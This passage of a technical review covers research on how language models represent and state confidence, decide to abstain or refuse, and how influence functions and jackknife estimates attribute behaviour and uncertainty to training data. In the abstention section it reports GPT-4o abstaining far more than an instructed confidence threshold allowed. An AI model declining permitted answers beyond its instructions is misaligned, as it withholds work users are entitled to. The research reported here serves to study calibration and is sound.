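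To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the flow of information from the line break to the colon changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. With the original prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the more than 100 tokens in between. They call storage the dominant route, but the blocking test alone does not show that, since about four in five ratings stayed the same when the line break was blocked.

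The stored signal contains information beyond token confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

The main objection to this kind of research is that a probe may detect a signal that has no effect on the model's stated confidence. These experiments found such a signal at the token after the line break. Probes could read confidence there, but steering, swapping and averaging out the activations had no effect on the rating. Probing alone would have suggested that both this token and the line break were sources of the rating. Changing the activations at the line break does change the rating, which answers the objection for that token, but it does not show that the stored signal is a judgement about whether the answer is true.

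### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses probes to compare how models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence. One probe predicted how often a model would get each question right over 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance on test questions and the confidence probe explained 85%, but their weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but fails to express it.

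The perpendicular weights are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If two activations have a correlation of 0.9, and one probe uses only the first while another uses only the second, the probes' weights are perpendicular but their predictions have a correlation of 0.9. Miao and Ungar's two probes also used activations from different prompts, one for only an answer and the other for only a rating. When they instead compared differences between averages, the cosine reached +0.26 for prompts for only a rating and −0.63 for prompts for both. The angle between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the measurement method and the prompt.

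Steering gives firmer evidence that stated confidence can move independently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, steering lowered the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.5% to 18.9% or raised it to 88.3%, in runs where the model gave only a rating. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer, and report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This is useful, but the correction came from a probe the researchers had trained on answers marked right or wrong, rather than from the model itself.

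### Whether confidence controls abstention

Stated confidence matters more if it is connected to what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how models decide whether to answer or abstain, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into four-option multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results apply to models that abstain fairly readily.

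The experiment had four phases:

1. The models answered without an option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, and a separate run collected verbal confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it chose among the five options.
4. The instructions told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

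They calibrated the probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on other questions, and call the result calibrated confidence.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty or wording or the availability of relevant articles, with a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any alternative. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain.

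The tendency is strong, but it leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. The pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes, was only 0.106 for confidence alone. Accuracy rose from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those GPT-4o chose to answer. Its calibrated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 90% of the time, so a strict confidence cut-off that rejected as many questions as GPT-4o declined should have raised accuracy to roughly 90%.

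Steering had a much larger effect. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

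This division is less informative than it looks. The researchers made the steering direction from questions that differed in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so steering along it should change abstention almost by construction. And because Gemma always picks the most probable option, shifting probability between answering and abstaining is nearly the same as changing the decision. The experiment shows that researchers can control abstention through the middle layers, but it cannot distinguish low confidence from reluctance to answer. Confidence predicted abstention even though the researchers had measured it before abstaining was an option, which is better evidence that confidence matters.

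The fourth phase gave a simple rule for GPT-4o. Leaving aside a small correction for difficulty, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T_{50}\approx 1.80\times\text{confidence}-97.6 ,$$

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered at any threshold up to 80%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. The original instructions hardly affected Gemma, and the researchers chose a replacement from 20 paraphrases because it made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. That Gemma responds to thresholds at all is therefore partly a result of the selection.

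Verbal confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for calibrated confidence. The two kinds of confidence had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. To look for a common source, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. At their best, the probes explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence. The second result is less surprising, because the model calculates the options' probabilities from the activations at that token. At the end of the question, before the options, the probes explained almost none of the variance.

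The same activations contained little information about whether the answer was right. A probe for correctness ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 59% of the time (AUROC = 0.59), compared with 50% for guessing and 62% for calibrated confidence. Whether Gemma abstains therefore seems to depend on its confidence rather than on hidden information about correctness. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted accuracy much better, possibly because their questions varied more in difficulty.

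Steering at the token before the answer strongly affected abstention with multiple-choice questions, but that token had no influence on the stated rating in the trivia experiments. The format may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the candidate answers, so the model can assess them before it answers.

### Neurons that flatten the probabilities

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how "entropy neurons" in the last layer make a model less confident without changing its prediction. Just before calculating scores for the next token, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. Entropy neurons add activity in directions that have almost no effect on the scores. This increases the total, so the rescaling shrinks the activity that does affect the scores, and the model becomes less confident.

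Suppose only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by 4 points, which gives it a probability of 98%. If an entropy neuron doubles the size of the activations, the rescaling halves the lead to 2 points, and the probability falls to 88%, with the first token still ahead. Dividing the scores by a constant, as in the calibration of GPT-4o, has the same effect, but a neuron can vary how much the scores shrink from token to token.

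To test this account in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once normally and once with the rescaling frozen. Freezing the rescaling removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random ones. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, along with others that shift the probabilities towards each token's overall frequency. When a model continues a repeated passage, entropy neurons lower its confidence, which limits the penalty if the repetition breaks off. The account covers only the last step and does not explain what makes these neurons respond when lower confidence is warranted.

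### Familiar names and refusals

Another account explains how a model chooses between answering and refusing. It relies on tools that break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. These directions are also called features, but they are internal to the model, unlike input features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that features for known entities in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress a default refusal. On this account, the model declines unless it recognises the subject. A familiar name could then switch off the refusal even if the model has not learned the particular fact, leading to a confident mistake.

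Known-entity features also suppress refusals in Gemma 2 2B, according to Kazei, which supports the account. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extends the analysis beyond English. This weakness appears in Arabic, where the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features works the same way on this false answer as on correct ones. The features seem to register familiarity, whether or not what the model has learned is correct.

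*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a related limit when training a Llama model to refuse questions. The training examples were 1,000 false answers that did not draw on anything the model had learned about the subject. After training, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those where the error came from real associations with the subject. Training on the second kind of error did little better, with a refusal rate of 33%. A mistake about a familiar subject may produce activity inside the network much like that of correct recall.

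Kazei challenges the idea that refusal is always the default. In Qwen3-1.7B, answering seems to be the default, and refusal a distinct state that certain cues trigger. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ends, and nearly all such questions mention a year. Kazei also found no internal feature for making up an answer. The two models differ greatly in size and training, so each account may be right about its own model.

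Kazei's experiments also show a weakness of steering. Steering along any of three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, replaced most made-up answers with the opening words of a refusal, so successful steering does not identify a unique direction. Only about a third of these openings went on to become real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced real refusals at the same rate, so the steering had changed little beyond how the answer began.

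### Training a model to express uncertainty

Training can also create a link between confidence and accuracy where it is weak. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one model to state a confidence $p$ after its answer. The reward was $2p-p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is

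$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2qp-p^2 ,$$

which is highest at $p=q$. The model therefore does best when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right.

After training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The stated confidence also distinguishes between good and bad answers, which a model that always stated 36% could not do, even though it too would close the gap. The mean squared error of the stated confidence fell to 0.166, compared with 0.23 for a constant 36%.

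A second model learned to insert an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning, where a program could still look something up. It received 5 points for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

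The two types of training changed the network in different places. Training for stated confidence mostly changed it at the digits of the rating, and the activations kept much the same structure in every layer. Before training, the last layers produced high ratings for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, they gave many of the wrong answers low ratings. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the training sharpened an existing signal. Training for the marker affected more of the surrounding text, and the activations moved further from the original in the later layers.

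Some of that difference may have little to do with uncertainty. Before the marker training, the model finished with a proper answer line only 59% of the time, and afterwards it almost always did. Learning to do this could explain part of the changes in the late layers and part of the rise in accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%.

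## Influence functions: estimating the effect of one training example

The methods described so far explain a trained model through its inputs or internal activations. Training data attribution instead scores training examples by their effect on the model's behaviour. An influence function estimates how removing one example from the training set would change that behaviour (the leave-one-out effect) without retraining, using only the gradients and curvature of a single trained model.

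The idea goes back to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can shift an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

### The derivation

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training on $N$ examples minimises the average loss

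$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The query $q$ is the input whose loss we want to trace back to the training data. To estimate the effect of example $m$ on it:

1. Start at the trained parameters $\theta^*$. They minimise $J$, so the gradient of $J$ is zero there.
2. Give example $m$ slightly less weight by minimising $J(\theta)-\varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)$ instead. Setting $\varepsilon=1/N$ would remove the example altogether.
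3. At the new minimum, the gradient of this new objective must be zero, so $\nabla J(\theta)=\varepsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$.
4. Moving the parameters by a small step $\Delta$ changes $\nabla J$ by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The step must therefore satisfy $H\Delta\approx\varepsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$, which gives $\Delta\approx\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$.
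5. This step changes the query's loss by about $\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top\Delta$.

With $\varepsilon=1/N$, the estimated change in the query's loss is

$$I(z_m,q)=\frac1N\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example was helping. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it measures the effect of giving the example more weight. Later work often reverses the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

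The training gradient $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$ measures how sensitive the example's loss is to the parameters, and it is close to zero for an example that the model already fits. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many other examples, the curvature in that direction is high and the parameters hardly move. The query gradient then determines whether the parameter change matters for the query.

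Koh and Liang show why the Hessian is needed, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image with the same label as the test image seems helpful and every other image seems harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many harmful images had the same label as the test image.

They also used the scores to explain a model's mistakes. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The problem was not obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had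 larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

### A constant fitted to four numbers

A small example shows what the approximation leaves out. Suppose we fit a constant $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$ for each number $z$. The best constant is their mean, 4. Without the 10, it would be 2, a change of −2.

At $\theta=4$, the gradient for the 10 is $4-10=-6$, and the Hessian is 1. The influence function therefore predicts a change of $\frac14\times(-6)=-1.5$.

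The gap arises because the Hessian describes the curvature with all four numbers, but only three remain after the removal. Koh and Liang's derivation at first includes the removed example's own curvature, then drops it as negligible for small $\varepsilon$. If we keep it, the curvature falls from 1 to 0.75, and $-1.5/0.75$ gives exactly −2. With 1,000 numbers, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small. But in a larger model, a single unusual example may supply most of the curvature in some direction, and then the gap stays large no matter how many other examples there are.

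The last step of the derivation adds a second error. Suppose the query is a new observation of 3, so its loss is $\frac12(4-3)^2=0.5$ and its gradient is 1.

| Number removed | New constant | Predicted change in the query's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

The prediction for the 10 is impossible, because a loss of 0.5 cannot fall by 1.5. The true loss doesn't change, since the constant moves from one unit above the query to one unit below it. The predicted changes still put the four numbers in the right order. Researchers often evaluate influence scores by their ranking for this reason, but a good ranking doesn't mean the sizes are right.

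### Replacing the inverse Hessian

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. For each query, they solve for one vector, $s=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$, and take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. The solvers use only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

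One solver, conjugate gradients, goes through the whole training set at every step. The other, LiSSA, samples a few examples at a time and adds up the series

$$H^{-1}v=v+(I-H)v+(I-H)^2v+\dots$$

The series converges if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, but slowly where the curvature is low. In a direction with curvature 0.5, the inverse is 2, and the first ten terms sum to 1.998. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the inverse is 100, and the first ten terms sum to only 9.6.

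Neural networks also have directions with zero curvature, where the inverse is undefined, or negative curvature, where the trained parameters are not at a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda=0.01$, the inverse for a curvature of 1 hardly changes, but for a curvature of 0.0001 it drops from 10,000 to 99. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping a series like LiSSA's after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has nearly the same effect as extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. For ten steps of size 1, this is 0.1, which reduces an inverse of 100 to 9.1, close to the 9.6 above.

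Most current work also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. $G$ never has negative curvature for the usual losses, and the part of the Hessian it omits becomes small when the network fits the training examples closely.

$G$ is as large as the Hessian, so K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies it further. It treats each layer separately and uses the fact that a weight's gradient is the product of the activation $a$ entering the weight and the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. For each layer it stores the average products of activations with each other and of output gradients with each other, and combines them:

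$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx \mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[gg^\top].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. To invert the product, it is enough to invert the two small matrices.

This is exact only if activations and output gradients are independent. For example, with a single weight and two training examples, the average of $a^2g^2$ is 8 if the $(a,g)$ pairs are $(2,2)$ and $(0,0)$, but 0 if they are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. K-FAC gives 4 in both cases because it multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$.

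EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. A single weight has only one direction, so EK-FAC gets both cases right.

| Curvature kept for each layer | Numbers stored for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton block | About a trillion | Layers do not interact | Curvature shared between layers |
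| K-FAC | About 2 million | Activations and output gradients are also independent | How the two vary together on individual examples |
| EK-FAC | About 3 million | K-FAC's directions are the right ones | Interactions between those directions |

According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), EK-FAC provably approximates $G$ at least as closely as K-FAC does, measured by the squared errors of the entries. But the scores depend on the matrix's inverse, so a closer approximation does not guarantee better scores.

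Even when the inverse takes little computation, searching a whole dataset requires a gradient for every training example. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents each gradient either as a full matrix or as its two factors, $a$ and $g$. For each layer and operation, the software estimates how much computation each form needs and uses the one that needs less. The factors can also save space. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but for a text of 512 tokens the factors contain only 4.2 million numbers. The software can run several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four processors. But in these speed tests, each run scored only 512 training sequences, and the researchers compressed each factor to 64 dimensions where possible.

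### Why the estimates disagree with retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets both conditions, and its influence scores match retraining well. Neural networks generally meet neither. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the resulting disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

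1. **Warm-start gap:** the estimate describes a move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
2. **Proximity gap:** damping keeps the parameters closer to their trained values than retraining would.
3. **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
4. **Linearisation error:** the estimate follows a straight line where the true response is curved, as with the four numbers.
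5. **Solver error:** LiSSA and conjugate gradients solve for the vector $s$ only approximately.

They measured each part for networks ranging from small multilayer perceptrons to a two-layer language model, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The three gaps were larger than the two errors on every task. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

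Bae and colleagues also correlated the influence scores with the changes in test loss on MNIST. The last column is for an alternative target they propose, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
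| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, unrelated quantities would often show a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, so the first two columns show little evidence of a relationship. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, such as LeNet (0.52).

Koh and Liang had found a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not converged. They also retrained from the trained parameters, but their network had only 2,616 parameters, and they removed the 100 examples with the largest predicted effects. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably have effects too small to distinguish from the other effects of retraining.

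### The question that influence functions answer

The PBRF describes how a trained model would change if we raised its loss on one example while keeping its other behaviour as stable as possible. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x)$ for the network's output, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\bigr)-\varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

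The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For the loss $\frac12(y-t)^2$, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the two outputs, so the model's own predictions replace the original training targets. The second term raises the loss on example $m$, and the third is the damping.

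In the example with four numbers, suppose training stopped at 5 instead of 4. Retraining to the end without the 10 gives 2, a change of −3, but one unit of that change comes from finishing the training. The PBRF without damping gives a change of −1.67, and the influence function predicts −1.25. The difference between these last two values is linearisation error.

Bae and colleagues dispute earlier critics' claim that influence functions are "fragile". They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and argue that the PBRF can replace such retraining for purposes such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also estimates the PBRF, for language models.

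The high correlations support this less than they appear to. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, which is true for a very small change in an example's weight. The correlations therefore confirm that the linear approximation and the solver work reasonably well, but not that the PBRF is what someone asking for an explanation wants to know.

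The usefulness of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) depends on the question. It seems better than retraining for finding which examples still influence the finished model, because a new training run mixes an example's effect with the effects of longer training or of reaching a different minimum. But it can fail completely at identifying where a behaviour came from.

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has two training examples, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a target of 1 for both. Starting from zero weights, training gives $w_1=w_2=1$ and fits both examples exactly, so both training gradients and all influence scores are zero. The damped PBRF also predicts no change. But if we train from zero weights without the second example, $w_2$ stays at 0 and the model predicts 0 for $(0,1)$ instead of 1, even though that example's influence score was zero.

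Real networks rarely fit every example exactly, so their scores are not all zero, but the same problem can make the scores too low for examples that a network has learned well. The reply by Bae and colleagues therefore supports using influence functions to describe how the finished model responds to its data, but not to claim that the model would have behaved differently without a given example. Methods that follow the training run try to address this limitation by dropping the assumption that training has converged.

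### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Testing that claim requires retraining the model. Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect than removing one, and averaging over random seeds removes much of the noise, so recent work uses the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers retrain on random subsets of the training data and, for each subset, average the result for a query over seeds. The LDS is the rank correlation, across subsets, between these averages and the summed influence scores of the examples in each subset.

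*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare approximations of the Hessian. It used networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Every setting required 5,000 retrained models, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

The exact Hessian gave the best or nearly the best scores, followed in order by the full Gauss-Newton matrix, its separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences were larger in deeper networks and smaller near the end of training. For an eight-layer network, the table breaks down the total loss of accuracy from the exact Hessian to K-FAC into steps. "Matrix error" measures how poorly each approximation reproduces the inverse of the true Hessian.

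| Step | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| To separate layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| To EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| To K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the Gauss-Newton step contributed little matrix error but most of the LDS loss. The size of the matrix error is therefore a poor guide to which approximation does the most harm. Hong and colleagues treat the 71.6% as a drop in percentage points, but each column adds up to 100, so it is a share of a total that may be small. They also attribute most of the LDS loss to the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, but in their own results that step accounted for only 18% to 46% of the loss across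 all eight settings.

For larger networks, whose exact Hessian nobody can calculate, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues use a method called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer. At each step, it measures how far the current answer is from solving the equation and uses EK-FAC's inverse to correct it. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.01 and EK-FAC estimates 0.02. The inverse should be 100, but EK-FAC gives 50. The first correction raises this to 75, the second to 87.5 and the third to about 94. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can need thousands.

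ASTRA was tested on small regression tasks, image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2, for which 1,000 models were trained to obtain the true effects. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores of several models often raised this to 0.6. ASTRA used the same Gauss-Newton matrix and damping as EK-FAC, so the improvement came from solving the equation more accurately.

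The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several models. Part of that difference may come from the averaging. EK-FAC also needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which leaves more room for improvement.

In a further experiment, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. Low-curvature directions contain much of the useful information, but heavy damping and early stopping suppress them most. Some of the poor results critics have reported for influence functions may therefore come from the solver. An LDS of 0.5 is still only a moderate correlation, and it measures the combined effect of half the training data, so it doesn't establish that any single example's score is reliable.

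Two works from 2026 found no clear benefit from better curvature estimates, though neither checked its influence scores against retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) checked whether high-scoring examples contained the grammatical pattern or fact that a language model had learned from them. In their experience, EK-FAC's correction did not clearly improve on K-FAC. They compressed the gradients and rescaled them to equal length, which may have hidden a difference.

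*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reports that K-FAC did not consistently improve on plain products of gradients when choosing data to fine-tune a billion-parameter language model. That comparison used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and the paper suggests that this restriction may already capture most of the relevant curvature. The paper's formula also multiplies the gradients by the curvature itself, whereas an influence function multiplies them by its inverse.

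## Tracing uncertainty to noisy or missing training data

If removing individual training examples changes a prediction a lot, the prediction depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set. Leave-one-out effects can therefore help explain epistemic uncertainty as well as influence.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting more labelled examples from regions of the input space where epistemic uncertainty is high. For high aleatoric uncertainty, it suggests additional features or a more flexible model. Better labels also help if the noise comes from labelling mistakes.

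### A share of the variance for each example

The jackknife, a statistical method from the 1950s, estimates how much a prediction would vary if the training set were different. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, use a simplified form of it:

$$V(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat y(x)-\hat y^{(-i)}(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat y^{(-i)}(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ after training without example $i$. In linear regression, this doesn't require any retraining, because

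$$\hat y(x)-\hat y^{(-i)}(x)=a_i(x)\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the residual, the true answer for example $i$ minus the model's prediction. The weight $a_i(x)$ is how much the prediction for $x$ rises when the answer for example $i$ rises by 1. The leverage $h_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in its own prediction. The sum is a classical variance estimate known as HC3. It has one term for each training example, so each example has a share of the variance.

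For the constant fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, every weight and every leverage is 1/4. Removing only the 1, the 2, the 3 or the 10 changes the constant by 1, 0.67, 0.33 or −2, respectively. The squares of these changes sum to about 5.56, of which the 10 accounts for 72%, the 1 for 18%, the 2 for 8% and the 3 for 2%. Dividing by $1-h_i$ is the same correction that turned the influence function's −1.5 for the 10 into −2.

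The full jackknife also subtracts the average change from each change and multiplies the sum by $(n-1)/n$. In this example it gives 4.17, the textbook variance of a mean. With thousands of examples, the multiplier hardly matters.

We can't tell from a large share what is wrong with an example. If the 10 is a typing error for 2, correcting it lowers the sum from 5.56 to 0.22. If the 10 is genuine, collecting the same four numbers again lowers the sum only to 2.04. Deleting a genuine 10 would lower the sum to 0.5 but make the model overconfident.

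Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead look for examples that reduce uncertainty. They score a set of examples by how much the entropy at a query rises when they remove the set, so examples get credit for resolving uncertainty, not for having noisy labels. In a Gaussian model with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, removing any one of the four numbers raises the variance of the mean from $\sigma^2/4$ to $\sigma^2/3$. All four would therefore get the same score, although the 10 has by far the largest share of HC3.

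### Two estimators for deep networks

Nodet and George extend this approach to neural networks by assuming that a network's output changes almost linearly when its parameters move slightly. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, $\phi(x)$, then takes the place of the input features in the regression. The weights become

$$a_i(x)=\phi(x_i)^\top F_\lambda^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $F_\lambda$ is the sum of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ over the training examples plus a damping term. For large networks, they approximate this matrix with EK-FAC.

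They compare two estimators:

$$\text{Ho}(x)=\hat\sigma^2\sum_i a_i(x)^2,\qquad \text{HeC3}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)^2\left(\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2 .$$

Ho assumes the noise is the same everywhere (homoscedastic) and uses the average squared residual $\hat\sigma^2$ for every example. HeC3 lets the noise vary (heteroscedastic) and uses each example's corrected residual. Dividing HeC3 by Ho gives the average squared error on the training examples that matter for $x$, relative to the average over the whole training set.

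Suppose a model simply predicts the mean of each of three separate groups.

| Group | Examples | Average squared residual | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| Noisy | 100 | 9 | 0.049 | 0.092 | 1.87 |
| Sparse | 4 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The ratio distinguishes the ordinary group from the noisy one, but Ho does not. Both estimators are high for the sparse group. The ordinary group has the lowest ratio, so a low ratio does not indicate scarcity.

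A high ratio does not prove noise either. The sparse group has a higher ratio than the ordinary one, although they are equally noisy, because dividing by $1-h_i$ enlarges the residuals when there are few examples. Nodet and George found a larger discrepancy when they fitted networks to the curve $\sin(x)/x$ and measured the true variance by retraining on 100 simulated datasets. In a region with few examples and ordinary noise, HeC3 matched the total variance, while Ho severely underestimated it. Ho covers only the variation from the labels and misses the variation from which inputs were sampled.

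Both estimators can also fail completely where there are no data. If a fourth group had no examples, a penalty on large weights would set its prediction to zero, and removing any training example would leave that prediction unchanged. Ho and HeC3 would then both be zero, even though the model has learned nothing about the group. Real networks share parameters between groups, so the failure should be less extreme.

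### Noisy and missing classes

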